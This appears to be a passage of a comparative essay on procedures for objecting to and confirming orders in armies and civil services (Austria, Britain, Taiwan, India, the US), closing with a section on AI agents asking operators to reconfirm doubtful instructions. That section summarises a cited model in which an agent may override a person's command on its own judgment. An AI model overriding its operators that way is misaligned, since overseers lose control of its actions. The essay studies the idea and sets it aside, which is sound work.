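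The exception would do less harm if the superior had to put the order in writing afterwards. The sergeant may be unable to write when he sends the lorry into the meadow, but he can do so that evening. Section 6(5) does not require this. Baker recommends written confirmation for oral directions in general, including those the president gives during a briefing. He says that witnesses can document the direction at the time and that somebody should write it down as soon as feasible. He cites a minute of 19 July 1940 in which Winston Churchill stated that he gave all his directions in writing or should confirm them in writing immediately afterwards.

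Churchill's practice has the same advantage as India's rule for senior officials, since subordinates can get an order in writing without challenging anyone.

Urgency can also free a soldier from an order. Section 7 of the Austrian regulations allows soldiers to drop or change an order if events have obviously overtaken it, or if following it would obviously harm the service because of circumstances the superior did not foresee. They can do this only if they have neither time nor opportunity to report first, and they must still try to achieve what the superior wanted and report the change as soon as possible. If the meadow floods after the sergeant has left and the driver cannot reach him, the driver may take the road. German law does not let soldiers change an order in this way, according to Götz, although a German order also stops binding once events have obviously overtaken it.

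A related rule covers conflicting orders. Suppose a captain sends a driver to fetch ammunition, and on the way a major orders him to carry wounded soldiers instead. The driver must tell the major about the captain's order. If the major insists, or if there is no time to explain, the driver obeys the major and informs the captain as soon as he can. If the driver told the major about the first order, the major must also inform the captain.

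None of this has to be in writing, but the captain should hear about the change from two people. If the ammunition arrives late and the captain accuses the driver of disobedience, the driver then has more than his own word to rely on. A private can also use the rule against a major more easily than he could make a formal objection, because he doesn't have to claim that an order was improper.

### The superior's signature and the subordinate's note

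A soldier without a signed order can still make a record. The Orders Project advises service members to write down who gave the order, when and where, who witnessed it and what the circumstances were. It also advises them to make these notes at the time and keep them in a secure place.

A superior's signature is better evidence of an order than the soldier's own account. The superior can hardly deny giving the order or dispute its wording, and nobody has to decide whether the soldier is telling the truth. This matters in American trials because acting under orders can be a defence. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, the defence fails if the accused knew that the order was unlawful or if a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known. A signed order is strong evidence that the accused acted under orders, but it proves little about whether the accused knew the order was unlawful.

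The soldier's own note is weaker evidence of the order itself, because the soldier has a stake in how the events are told and the superior can contradict the note. But it can include things that a superior would be unlikely to sign. The driver can record that he warned the sergeant about the wet ground and that the sergeant laughed and refused to write the order down, none of which would appear in the Austrian keyword note.

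The weight of a soldier's note about a contested order depends mainly on when it was written. If a lorry gets stuck in a meadow, an entry made beforehand is more convincing than one made after the investigation began. Naming witnesses helps because others can check the account with them. It is better still to send the superior a short message repeating the order, such as "Confirming that I am to take lorry 3 across the meadow now", because the message records the time and gives the superior a chance to correct it. The lack of a correction is some evidence that the account was accurate, though the superior may not have read the message.

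As evidence of an order, an official record is weaker than a signature but stronger than a private note. Section 7 of the Austrian regulations requires orders received by telephone or radio to be written down if they concern militarily important facts, messages or plans. The regulations do not require a signature or specify who makes the entry, but it will usually have to be someone on the recipient's side, since the superior is at the other end of the line. The entry is still more credible than a private note because the soldier makes it as a duty and not in preparation for a dispute.

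An entry in a ship's log or a unit's war diary is hard to add later without leaving traces, because it stands between other dated entries, and colleagues who read the log can object if it is wrong. But the commander usually has authority over the record, so an officer who wants to log that the captain ignored a warning may need the captain to allow it. An entry that records only the order will not show that anyone disputed it.

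Private notes carry risks that official records avoid. A notebook with details of a planned operation may contain secrets, and Götz points out that both Austrian and German law punish even negligent disclosure of military secrets. Notes can also harm their author in court. If an American soldier writes "this is illegal" and then carries out the order, a prosecutor can use the entry to argue that the soldier knew. The Orders Project's list lowers this risk because it includes only facts about the order, not legal conclusions. But keeping notes does not remove a soldier's duty to refuse an order they know is illegal.

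The most useful record would put the soldier's objection and the superior's answer on the same sheet. Civil servants who object by e-mail get such a record almost automatically. The Austrian army could come close by requiring the superior to write a keyword for the objection, such as "wet ground", above the signature. The driver would then have proof of both the order and the warning, and the sergeant would have to look at the reason again before signing.

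## Written directions from ministers on public spending

Each British government department has an accounting officer, usually the permanent secretary (the civil servant at its head), who answers to Parliament for the department's money. If the accounting officer objects in writing to a spending plan and the minister insists on it, the minister replies with a written direction, a formal order to spend the money despite the objection. The government normally publishes both letters. Nicholas Macpherson, then head of the Treasury, told MPs in the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) that the procedure dates from 1880 and followed a scandal at an asylum for criminals outside Dublin.

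### Four tests for a spending plan

HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money*, the rulebook for government spending, requires accounting officers to test significant proposals for regularity, propriety, value for money and feasibility. Suppose a minister wants every school to have a new heating system by winter. The plan is irregular if the department lacks the legal power, the budget or the Treasury's consent for it. It is improper if it falls below the standards of public conduct, for example by breaking a commitment the government made to Parliament. It is poor value for money if insulating the buildings would achieve the same result for less, counting the cost to the public finances as a whole and not just to the department. It is not feasible if the country has too few engineers to finish by winter.

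An accounting officer can therefore object formally to a plan that is lawful but wasteful, whereas an Austrian civil servant could only advise against it. But the engineer in the department who notices the shortage cannot use the procedure and has to persuade the permanent secretary to act.

The accounting officer first tells the minister about the problem and looks for a way to change the plan so that it meets the required standards. If the minister still wants to go ahead, the accounting officer must ask for a written direction and name the standard the plan fails. The request has no set form. A minister who gives the direction orally must promptly confirm it in writing.

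When an MP asked Macpherson what happens if the minister refuses to give a direction, he replied that the proposal does not go ahead. A minister who wants the money spent therefore has to sign, as in Austria, where an order lapses without written confirmation.

### Who receives the letters and who answers for the decision

Once the direction arrives, the accounting officer must follow it "without further ado". The officer must also promptly copy the papers to two committees of MPs (the Public Accounts Committee and the committee that oversees the department), the Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office, and the Treasury Officer of Accounts.

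The accounting officer must also publish the request and the direction promptly on the government's website, unless the public interest requires confidentiality. Even then, the same four recipients get the papers, with an explanation of when publication is likely.

According to the Institute for Government, a think tank, the accounting officer carries out the decision but the minister bears responsibility for it. Peter Riddell, then the institute's chief executive, told the trade magazine Civil Service World that a direction protects permanent secretaries when they appear before a committee. If MPs ask about the decision, the accounting officer explains the minister's course of action.

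A direction does not make irregular spending regular, permit unlawful action or stop a court from finding the spending unlawful. The accounting officer must also try to bring the plan up to standard later and, if circumstances change, check whether the direction still covers it. A minister who directs unlawful spending puts the official in an awkward position, because under the guidance the official must comply immediately, but the direction does not permit anything unlawful.

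### The Rwanda letters

On 13 April 2022 Matthew Rycroft, permanent secretary at the Home Office, wrote to the home secretary, Priti Patel, about her plan to send some asylum seekers to Rwanda, whose government would process their claims and take over legal responsibility for them. In *Letter from Matthew Rycroft to Rt Hon Priti Patel (accessible)*, Rycroft (2022) found the plan regular, proper and feasible, but could not conclude that it was value for money.

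He reasoned that the plan would save money only if it deterred people from entering the country illegally. He considered the evidence of a deterrent effect highly uncertain and did not believe anyone could obtain enough. He added that the plan might still work and that it was entirely appropriate for Patel to make the judgement. He required her written instruction to proceed and promised to follow it.

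Patel replied the same day in *Response from Rt Hon Priti Patel to Matthew Rycroft (accessible)* (2022). She accepted that the government could not accurately model the deterrent effect from the start, but argued that doing nothing would also do harm. The asylum system cost more than £1.5 billion a year, the government was spending over £4.7 million a day on hotels for migrants, and people were dying on the crossing. She thought it would be imprudent to let the lack of modelling delay the policy, and directed Rycroft to proceed immediately.

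The two letters largely agree on the facts. They differ on whether to spend public money on a policy whose effect was uncertain, which is a reasonable question to leave to an elected minister. In the legal commentary *What the Home Secretary's Ministerial Direction on Rwanda signifies*, Green (2022) argues that the direction meant only that the department's most senior official wanted Patel to take responsibility for the decision. It did not prove that the policy was wrong, unworkable or unlawful.

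Neither letter gives a figure for the cost of the scheme, though Rycroft mentioned its "high cost". Dunton (2022), in *Rwanda asylum scheme will boost Home Office staff wellbeing, Patel says*, put it at £120 million. In a letter to two parliamentary committees in December 2023, Rycroft (2023) reported a payment of £100 million that April and expected another £50 million in the 2024–25 financial year. He wrote that the 2022 direction covered all these payments. If the direction had stated a maximum sum, the minister would have had to sign again once spending exceeded it.

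The exchange was also limited to the problems Rycroft had recognised. In November 2023 the UK Supreme Court held the policy unlawful because asylum seekers sent to Rwanda risked being returned to countries where they would be in danger. Rycroft had not warned of this in the published letters, since he had satisfied himself that the policy was regular and objected only on value for money.

### How many directions ministers issue

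The Institute for Government counted 55 directions between 1990 and February 2015, or about two a year. By April 2024 its total had reached 104, so ministers had issued almost as many in those nine years as in the previous twenty-five.

The pandemic explains part of the increase. According to Civil Service World's *Ministerial directions shot up amid pandemic, analysis finds*, ministers issued seven directions in 2018, five in 2019 and 19 in 2020. Most of the 2020 directions concerned support for businesses, and six from the business secretary, Alok Sharma, appeared in June.

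The Northern Ireland Audit Office compared the UK government with the three devolved ones, which have similar procedures.

| Directions issued | UK government | Northern Ireland | Scotland | Wales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 to early 2020 | 56 | 36 | 5 | 1 |
| Early 2020 to October 2022 | 26 | 69 | 0 | 0 |
| Of these, related to Covid | 15 | 51 | 0 | 0 |

Value for money is the most common ground for directions from the UK government, while officials have rarely cited feasibility, which became a ground only in 2011. In Northern Ireland, permanent secretaries cited value for money 56 times for the 69 directions issued from 2020. They cited affordability eight times, although the local guidance does not list it as a ground. These eight requests came after the power-sharing government collapsed in February 2022 without an agreed budget.

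The government's collection, *Ministerial Directions*, has sections for 2025 and 2026 but gives no totals. The number of published directions is only a minimum. Asked whether ministers had issued any confidential directions since July 2024, Murray answered for the Treasury that it does not publish such information (*Ministerial Powers*, 2026). The early figures may also omit some directions on value for money, because until December 1994 departments had to tell the Treasury only about directions on propriety and regularity (Hansard, 1999).

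Not every direction reflects a dispute. Civil Service World's *Perm secs told to seek ministerial directions to provide 'statutory cover'* reports that the heads of the Treasury and the Brexit department told colleagues to seek directions for Brexit preparations if they were unsure whether legislation covered the spending. During the pandemic, permanent secretaries in Northern Ireland believed they could not have released urgent funds without directions. In both cases officials and ministers could agree on the spending, and the direction gave officials authority that the normal rules did not. The number of directions is therefore a poor measure of how often officials think their ministers are wasting money.

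### The South African and French rules

Section 64 of South Africa's Public Finance Management Act of 1999 makes a similar procedure law. Any ministerial directive with financial implications for a department must be in writing from the start. If carrying it out is likely to cause unauthorised expenditure (overspending a budget or using it for the wrong purpose), the accounting officer is responsible for that expenditure unless he or she has warned the minister in writing. A minister who decides to proceed must put the decision and the reasons in writing. The accounting officer must then promptly file a copy with the National Treasury, the Auditor-General and, for a provincial department, the provincial treasury.

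Suppose a minister orders a department to pay for a conference with money that parliament voted for school meals. The accounting officer warns that this would be unauthorised, and the minister insists in writing. The auditor then has the minister's reasons on file before examining the year's accounts. The filing rule does not apply if the minister instead orders the department to pay for an overpriced conference from the correct budget, but a British accounting officer would have to ask for a direction in that case.

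The South African rule requires ministers to give reasons. The British guidance does not, though Patel gave them. The South African rule also protects the accounting officer from the moment of the written warning, so a minister cannot leave the official responsible by refusing to reply.

France changed its rules with an ordinance of March 2022, in force since January 2023. Judges at the Court of Accounts, the national audit body, can fine public managers for serious breaches of financial rules that cause significant financial harm. A manager who acted on a superior's prior written order can escape the fine, and responsibility passes to the superior. A minister's written order also protects the manager, provided the minister had been properly informed about the matter. This condition gives managers a reason to describe the problem fully, because an order obtained by hiding it may not protect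 them.

The French court cannot fine ministers for what they do in office, so if a minister signs the order, the manager is protected and there may be nobody left for the court to punish. British ministers do not face a fine for a direction either, but MPs receive the letters promptly and can question the ministers. The French exemption does not require the order to be sent to parliament or an auditor, so the order may be disclosed only when the manager needs it as a defence.

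### What an outside copy adds

A signed confirmation kept private helps an official who later has to prove what happened, but only if someone asks, and the superior may be the only other person who knows it exists. If a copy goes to an auditor, it is the auditor's job to ask about it. The auditor can also compare the spending with the department's other spending and review it again after the money has been spent.

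In Northern Ireland, the permanent secretary must send the papers on a direction to the Comptroller and Auditor General within four weeks of its approval. The auditor checks that everyone followed the procedure and passes the papers to the assembly's Public Accounts Committee, which can question the permanent secretary. In the assembly's 2017–2022 term, the committee also had the auditor monitor the spending under each direction.

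Sending a copy of the direction outside the department does not stop the spending. Patel gave her direction on 13 April 2022, and the government published the Rwanda partnership the next day and the letters on 16 April, the Saturday of the Easter weekend. MPs could criticise the decision afterwards but had no chance to consider the objection before it was made.

Northern Ireland requires a second approval before an official may act on a minister's written direction. The finance minister must approve the direction, or the whole power-sharing government must if it affects other departments. A minister from another party may therefore have to agree. This extra step causes delay, and in 2022 three directions stalled because the finance minister left office before deciding on them. The first minister and deputy first minister can jointly approve urgent cases.

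An outside check also needs someone to carry it out. Northern Ireland had no sitting Public Accounts Committee after the assembly dissolved in March 2022, and 14 directions had still not been scrutinised when the audit office reported. The auditor also found that some departments had sent late or incomplete papers.

### Whether officials ask too rarely

The National Audit Office's *Accountability to Parliament for taxpayers' money* (2016) concluded that accounting officers were not using their power effectively. It said that two large programmes, a payment scheme for farmers and the health service's national IT programme, had gone ahead without a direction despite clear value-for-money problems. Accounting officers appeared to lack the confidence to challenge ministers, partly because civil servants believed that doing so would damage their careers. The report drew partly on the auditors'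 own perceptions from working across the civil service. The Public Accounts Committee agreed with the criticism, according to Civil Service World's *Publish accounting officers' concerns on risky policies, say MPs*.

MPs also noticed that directions often concerned small sums. In one case reported by Civil Service World, an official sought a direction over £1.7 million for firms that took on apprentices from a closed steelworks. One MP contrasted such cases with a border computer system that had cost many millions without anyone raising a formal objection.

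The senior officials who gave evidence in 2016 had two answers. The first was that failures are easier to see afterwards. John Manzoni, chief executive of the civil service, argued that people who start a complicated project often do not know it will go wrong, so they have no grounds to ask for a direction. This is a fair point about the early stages of a project, but it is less convincing for programmes that ran for almost a decade, as both the auditors' examples did.

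The second answer was that the possibility of a direction changes proposals before anyone asks for one. Macpherson described officials telling ministers that one version of a plan would raise value-for-money issues and another would not, with perhaps a "shirty email" threatening to insist on a direction. Jeremy Heywood, then head of the civil service, said such talks on large projects usually lead to a smaller project or a longer timetable. Durrant likewise writes in *The increase in ministerial directions should not become a habit* that ministers normally pursue other options after a warning.

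The threat probably works this way, since ministers have an obvious reason to avoid a published letter criticising their plans. But the evidence comes mainly from insiders, and the witnesses in 2016 were defending a system they ran. The National Audit Office accepted that discussions about possible directions could have an "invisible" good influence, but pointed out that nobody could know how systematically this happened. They could not know because, as the 1999 answer in Hansard shows, the government kept no central record of formal dissent that did not lead to a direction.

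The government published no directions from 2011 to 2014, which suggests that embarrassment matters too. Heywood recalled that both parties in the coalition government wanted to avoid directions. He also argued that ministers who were cutting budgets were readier to accept advice about value for money. Macpherson thought the change came in January 2015, when ministers decided to support a coal mine, Hatfield Colliery, against the accounting officer's view. Both sides then realised that a direction did little harm to the minister who gave it. The government elected in May 2015 had issued eight directions by February 2016. It was still cutting spending, so Macpherson's explanation fits the sudden rise better than Heywood's.

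If directions become routine, though, they become less of a threat. The Northern Ireland Audit Office notes that requesting one can show strength in a permanent secretary, or it can show risk aversion, as a way to pass a difficult decision to the minister. The office could not explain why directions were so much more common in Northern Ireland than elsewhere in the UK and recommended that officials find out. The assembly's committee had found no improper directions by the end of its 2017–2022 term.

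An official who asks for a direction can also be wrong. Macpherson requested one during the financial crisis for a scheme to insure banks' assets. The government made a small profit on the scheme, and he told MPs that he slightly regretted asking. The direction still served its purpose by letting the minister take a risk that Macpherson was not prepared to take on his own authority.

A partial remedy has been to record the official's judgement even when no direction follows. Accounting officers must now write an assessment of each of the government's riskiest and most expensive projects against the four standards, and publish a summary. In 2016 Heywood wanted such assessments to stay confidential so that officials would write frankly. The National Audit Office's *Accounting Officer assessments* (2022) describes them as helping both officials to decide and Parliament to scrutinise the decision.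 A published summary may well be more cautious than a private note, but it gives MPs something to compare with the project's results.

The Treasury could also help settle the argument about whether the threat of requesting a direction influences plans even when no direction is issued. Its guidance already encourages accounting officers to discuss a possible direction with it before they finalise the request. Each year, it could publish the number of these discussions and how many ended in a changed plan, a dropped plan or a direction. MPs could then judge how often the threat works, without reading private advice.

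## How often officials object, and what happens to them

Anyone can count the directions that British ministers publish, but an ordinary official's objection is much harder to count because it leaves at most an e-mail or a note in a file. The Austrian judgments discussed earlier come from disputes that reached a court, and officials whose superiors dropped an order had no reason to go there. Interviews can uncover some of the cases that never became disputes.

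### Nine officials in Taiwan

In *從法意識的觀點看繼受法律的在地實踐*, a master's thesis at National Chengchi University, Lin (2011) asked whether Taiwanese officials actually used the objection procedure that Taiwan had adopted from Germany in 2003. Between November 2010 and March 2011, he interviewed nine current or former officials, most for more than two hours. Four were managers, four held lower posts and one was a police officer. Lin recorded the interviews, had the interviewees check the transcripts and then examined six of their disputes in detail.

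All nine had disagreed with a superior at some point. Only one had used the statutory procedure to ask for a written order, and none knew of a colleague who had done so.

The others relied on informal methods. One manager drafted two options and let her superior choose, so that the file would show who had decided. Several delayed the work until the superior lost interest or gave it to someone else. Superiors used informal methods too, such as writing instructions on sticky notes that peel off without a trace. One official glued the notes to the file before archiving it, and kept a diary of instructions that came without a note.

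The same official described superiors who repeatedly returned a draft refusal until the clerk changed it to an approval. The file then showed the approval as the clerk's own proposal. Written confirmation is meant to have the opposite effect, because it names the person who insisted.

Lin found his interviewees through his former workplace, his university and people he knew, and he mostly chose disputes that had gone badly. His study therefore explains how officials avoid the procedure but cannot show how often they do so. He also did the research before Taiwan began requiring a signature in 2017.

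### The one who asked for it in writing

The exception among the nine had worked on planning and procurement for a local government. The head of his agency wanted to buy a system that a retired senior official had already developed. The price was 500,000 Taiwan dollars at first and 2.5 million two weeks later. Purchases of a million or more normally required an open tender, and his superiors discussed how to keep other bidders from winning.

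The official refused to prepare the purchase, cited the statute and asked for the order in writing. When his superior would not put it in writing, the official e-mailed him a list of the times, places and contents of their conversations. The superior was furious. Under the statute the order now counted as withdrawn, but the superior had a colleague who had just joined the unit do the paperwork. The order had lapsed only for the official who objected, which is the weakness of deemed withdrawal described earlier.

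The official's name later disappeared from a list of staff to be commended for an important project, and his appraisal that year was only second-grade. He was certain that his superiors had done this on purpose, but Lin had only his account of their motives.

The interviewees said that an official who demands a written order "goes black", meaning that superiors mark them as a troublemaker. Superiors can then move the official to an unimportant post at the same grade, pass them over for promotion or return every draft with a request for more documents. One manager feared this treatment more than formal discipline. Her fear makes sense, because an official can appeal against a reprimand but can hardly prove that a superior returned drafts out of revenge.

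During the 2003 debate in Taiwan's parliament, a member, Huang Defu, warned that officials who won an appeal would find it hard to stay in their agency and might also find it hard to leave, because agencies talk to each other. Parliament responded with a rule that if an official wins an appeal and another agency asks for that official by name within three years, the current agency cannot block the transfer.

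That protection helps only officials who win. Lin searched the decisions of the commission that hears civil servants' appeals and found 42 that cited the article on objections. Half concerned disciplinary measures, and most of the others transfers or work assignments. The commission rejected 40 of the appeals and declined to consider the other two. In almost all the decisions, it stressed the duty to obey and ignored the right to ask for a written order.

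These figures do not prove that officials who object always lose, because the commission may cite the article mainly when reminding someone of the duty to obey and rely on other provisions when it rules for the official. Still, these decisions would not have encouraged an official who read them before objecting.

Two interviewees raised a practical problem unrelated to revenge. A clerk usually needs the superior's approval to close a case. If the superior lets the unlawful order lapse but refuses to approve a lawful decision, the case stays open, the deadline passes and the clerk gets the blame for the delay.

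Most interviewees nonetheless wanted to keep the rule. They saw it as a last resort against an exceptionally bad superior, and some thought its existence might deter one.

### The erased residents of Slovenia

Lin's interviewees often recognised a doubtful order and then worked out how an objection would harm them. Žgur (2026), in *The obedience dilemma*, thinks officials often do not reach that second step. His main hypothesis is that when the law conflicts with pressures inside an organisation, officials tend to yield to the pressures, at least up to a point. He also expects this tendency to be stronger in armies than in ministries, because soldiers receive more intensive training in obedience.

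In his explanation, training and repetition teach officials to respond to the source of an order without examining its content. This usually works well because most orders are lawful. But officials who have followed a hundred lawful circulars from the ministry will probably also follow an unlawful one. Superiors strengthen the habit because they control promotions and transfers.

Žgur's example is the removal of more than 25,000 people from Slovenia's register of permanent residents. When Slovenia left Yugoslavia in June 1991, it gave residents from the other Yugoslav republics six months to apply for citizenship on favourable terms. More than 170,000 obtained it. The rest had not applied or had been refused, and the new law on foreigners was to cover them from 26 February 1992. The law did not specify what would happen to their right of residence.

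In an unpublished circular on 27 February, the interior ministry told local offices to "clean up" the registers and declared these people's identity documents invalid, even those that Slovenian authorities had issued. Local officials then removed the people from the register. Those removed lost the right to live in the country, and many also lost work permits, pensions or their homes.

The case shows that a ministry can use a circular to get local officials to carry out a grave injustice. It is weaker evidence that organisational pressure led officials to disregard the law, because they would have had to see that the order conflicted with it. The law was vague, and Slovenian courts, including the Supreme Court, upheld the removals until the Constitutional Court intervened in 1999. A registry clerk may also have honestly believed the removals were lawful, although Žgur assumes that officials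 could and should have known otherwise.

Žgur also assumes that nobody objected, but admits in a footnote that some officials may have protested internally without the public learning of it. In that case the ministry would have ignored their objections, which is a different failure from automatic obedience. Interviews with former registry staff could help settle this, as could a comparison of the local offices, if some delayed the removals or asked the ministry for an explanation. The case cannot test his second hypothesis, since it involves only one kind of organisation.

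He concludes that better legal rules cannot solve the problem on their own. Slovenia's Civil Servants Act, as he describes it, lets officials ask for an oral order to be put in writing and refuse even the written order if it requires unlawful conduct. This is more generous than Austrian law. But he does not examine whether the registry staff had any such rule in 1992, so the case cannot show that such a rule would have failed.

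But the case shows a limit of written confirmation. A demand for a signature deters superiors who are embarrassed by an order or afraid of the consequences, but it has little effect on a ministry that regards the order as its official policy. The ministry had already put its order in writing and sent it to offices throughout the country, so it would hardly have hesitated to repeat it to a clerk who objected.

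### Outside help in the Balkans and the United States

Officials who fear a superior need someone outside the hierarchy to turn to. CIDS, a Norwegian centre, found that the civil service laws of Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Kosovo, Montenegro and North Macedonia generally lacked an effective external complaint procedure for officials who suffered for refusing an improper order. The finding appears in *Indicator 2. External mechanisms providing sanctions against violators of the respective rules*, part of the centre's comparison of civil service laws with scores for 2021.

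It named two exceptions. North Macedonia's anti-corruption law gives the task to the State Anti-Corruption Commission, and Albania has a commissioner who checks whether authorities follow civil service law. The centre assessed the laws, not their use, so we cannot tell from its finding how many officials suffer reprisals or whether these two bodies help them. The Taiwanese appeal decisions show that officials can complain to an outside body and still lose.

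The United States has a stronger law on paper. The Follow the Rules Act, which President Trump signed in 2017, prohibits agencies from firing, demoting or otherwise punishing civilian federal employees for refusing an order that would violate the law, including agency rules and regulations (Gotbaum and O'Keefe, 2026, *When told to break the law, must feds just follow orders?*).

The Act protects refusal, whereas the Austrian procedure protects an official who is waiting for an answer. An American employee does not have to obey an unlawful order even if the superior signs it. But bodies such as the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, ultimately decide whether the order was unlawful, not the employee. An Austrian official whose legal concern turns out to be mistaken was still right to wait for confirmation, while an American who refuses for the same mistaken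 reason risks losing the case.

Employees can also complain to the Office of Special Counsel, but Gotbaum and O'Keefe write that the administration has systematically undermined both bodies. A ban on reprisals gives employees little protection if no independent body enforces it.

They also state that most federal employees have never heard of the Act, but they cite no survey, so this is an informed impression. Their example is the Social Security Administration. A court order had prohibited DOGE, the cost-cutting team then led by Elon Musk, from accessing the agency's records, but many employees kept giving it access because they feared losing their jobs.

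The example does not show whether these employees were unaware of the Act or knew about it but did not trust the complaint bodies to protect them. A leaflet might have helped if they were unaware of it, but more information would have changed little if they lacked trust.

Gotbaum and O'Keefe's other example is less convincing. In January 2026 Tracee Mergen, a supervisor in the FBI's Minneapolis office, resigned after her superiors told her to stop investigating an immigration agent who had killed a woman named Renée Good. They suggest that Mergen could have refused instead, but the Act covers only unlawful orders, and they do not identify a law that the order to stop would have broken. Asking for the order and its legal basis in writing would at least have shown her whether she had legal grounds to refuse.

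### Routine written orders in India

India's senior officials must get a superior's instructions in writing or have them confirmed in writing afterwards, even if nobody disputes the order. Under Rule 3(3) of their conduct rules, the superior should normally give directions in writing and must confirm any oral direction in writing.

An office manual, which the government circulated with a reminder about *The All India Services (Conduct) Rules, 1968*, explains what to do when a minister's office gives an order by telephone. A member of the minister's personal staff who passes on an oral order must confirm it in writing immediately. If the order conflicts with the rules, the official must report this to the secretary, the civil servant who heads the department, and ask for clear orders. For example, if a minister's assistant tells an official to award a contract without a tender, the official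 would write to the secretary that the tender rules do not allow this and ask how to proceed. The secretary then has to deal with the minister, whom a junior official would find hard to confront.

The personnel ministry sent the reminder to all ministries in April 1988 because it had learned of cases in which officials had ignored these rules. It sent a copy to the state governments a year later.

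In 2011 a group of retired senior officials asked the Supreme Court of India for better protection from political pressure. In *T.S.R. Subramanian & Ors. Vs Union of India & Ors* (2013), the court held that civil servants cannot act on oral instructions. Officials who receive one should record it in the file, because otherwise they cannot later claim that the decision was somebody else's.

In Austria, an oral order lapses if an official objects and the superior does not confirm it. The judges did not declare such a rule in this passage. They placed much of the burden on the official, who has to make the record and may anger the superior by doing so. But state governments often transferred officials for political reasons, a common form of reprisal, so the judges ordered the national and state governments to arrange minimum terms in each post. Secure terms make it less risky for an official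 to write down what a minister orders by telephone.

According to The Hindu, the judges also based the ruling on the fact that citizens cannot use India's freedom of information law to request an oral order that nobody recorded. The newspaper reported that the judges gave the states three months to issue directions like Rule 3(3).

Just after that deadline passed, the government answered a question in the lower house of parliament about its response to the ruling. In the Lok Sabha's *Influence on Public Servants* (2014), the minister said that the service rules for central government staff and senior officials already contained such provisions. He did not say which states had issued directions or how often superiors confirmed their oral orders. His reply is poor evidence of compliance, because the government had admitted in 1988 that officials did not always follow rules of this kind.

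### Why objections may be rare

The Taiwanese interviews suggest that superiors give unlawful orders often enough for these procedures to be useful, though the interviewees were a small and selected group. The police officer told Lin that patrols were not supposed to fine overloaded gravel lorries of certain colours, because they belonged to yards owned by local councillors. When a colleague fined two of them anyway, one of the councillors shouted at the head of the precinct and later had the precinct's budget cut.

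No superior needed to give a formal order in this case, because new officers learned about the colours from their colleagues. An objection procedure is hard to use against a shared but unstated understanding. Some officials may also not notice that an order is unlawful. One interviewee who prepared penalties thought that any penalty within the statutory range was lawful, even when her superior reduced it under outside pressure.

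The interviews more directly support the explanation that officials stay silent because they fear reprisal. The official who asked for a written order believed he had been punished for it, and his colleagues in other agencies expected the same treatment if they asked. But officials who stay silent may find it easier to blame their superiors than to admit that they did not want the trouble.

Superiors may also back down before anyone writes anything, as British permanent secretaries say ministers do. There is some sign of this in Taiwan, where one manager said that his office sent doubtful cases to its own lawyers and that superiors usually respected their opinion. If this happens often, a small number of formal objections is a sign of success. But the procurement official's superior stopped pressing him without giving up on the purchase, so a superior who drops an order with one official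 may still pursue it through another.

A study of one ministry could separate these explanations. Suppose a ministry with 2,000 officials records four objections in a year. Researchers could survey all of them anonymously, with concrete questions such as whether anyone had asked them to skip a required hearing. Asking only about "unlawful orders" would miss officials who did not recognise one. Auditors could also check a random sample of decisions for legal faults and, where they found any, ask who had wanted the decision made that way. If both methods found very few unlawful orders, four objections would be no cause for concern.

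Suppose instead that 200 officials report receiving such an order, and most of them did not object. The researchers should ask why, and also compare the appraisals, promotions and transfers of those who did object with those of similar colleagues over the next three years. They could also check whether officials who are about to retire object more often, since they have less to lose. If they do, and if the careers of those who objected suffer, fear is a good explanation for the others' silence.

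If most of the 200 did speak up and their superiors dropped the order, the files should show it. Two of Lin's interviewees pointed out that electronic filing systems record when an official submitted each version of a draft. Researchers could compare the versions before and after a conversation with the superior. They could also check whether the same task later went to somebody else, since the official's warning succeeded only if the superior dropped the order entirely.

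Žgur's idea about habit needs testing by experiment. Researchers could show officials an invented order with a legal fault, telling half that it came from their own ministry and half that a student had drafted it. If the second group found the fault much more often, that would indicate that an order's source affects how carefully officials read it.

Some countries could start with simpler figures. Chile already requires officials and superiors to send their messages about a confirmed order to the next higher authority, which could count these cases each year. The count would leave out cases where the superior backed down or the official never objected, but it would show how often superiors insist in writing on an order that a subordinate considers illegal.

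## Asking an AI system's operator to reconfirm an instruction

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks with software tools, for example by changing a database or sending e-mails. Like the benefits clerk who was told to skip a hearing, an agent can receive an instruction that seems to break a rule. Its designers can make it check with the operator, the person or organisation that deploys the agent and is entitled to instruct it, before it acts. To reconfirm the instruction, the operator explicitly repeats it on the record after the agent has stated a concern about it.

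Under routine approval, an agent may ask for permission before every purchase or file change, whether or not anything looks wrong. A request for reconfirmation differs because it also gives the operator a reason to hesitate.

### The steps of a reconfirmation

1. The agent states exactly what it is about to do and what its specific concern is.
2. It pauses that act and everything that depends on it.
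3. It puts the question to someone entitled to decide it.
4. That person gives an explicit answer that refers to this act.
5. The system records the question and the answer together.
6. The agent carries out the act as confirmed, or stops.

A message such as "Are you sure you want to continue?" fails at the first step, as the police colonel's demand for a written order did.

An agent's reason for asking need not be legal. The broader EU and Polish conditions for requesting confirmation suit agents better than the Austrian one, since many doubtful instructions will contain a simple error, such as the wrong folder or an extra zero in a payment.

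This procedure is an inference from the civil service rules described earlier, not a published standard for AI systems. *Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) compares AI agents with employees in organisations generally, rather than civil servants specifically, and matches "escalation to manager" with a trigger that brings in a human. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) builds on principles of computer security.

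*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) starts from the example of guide dogs, which refuse to cross a road when a car is coming. In its model, an agent infers the plan behind a command and checks it against standing goals such as the person's safety. If they conflict, the agent proposes an alternative, asks for clarification or, if necessary, overrides the command. Reconfirmation leaves out the override, so the agent may stop but may not do something else that it considers better.

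### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, on 29 October 2026. In one example that comes close to reconfirmation, an agent that pays invoices automatically should ask before paying one whose bank details have changed, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). More generally, the model should state its assumption or ask when something is unclear, sensitive or expensive. A business that uses such an agent still has to decide who may answer, because a fraudster who sent the new bank details would also confirm them.

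Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that GPT should check with people when it expects that they might not endorse their own request on reflection. In OpenAI's example, someone might regret sending an angry e-mail. GPT can point this out, but it must not treat its prediction of what the person would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. It should also flag disagreements and support human attempts to correct it or shut it down.

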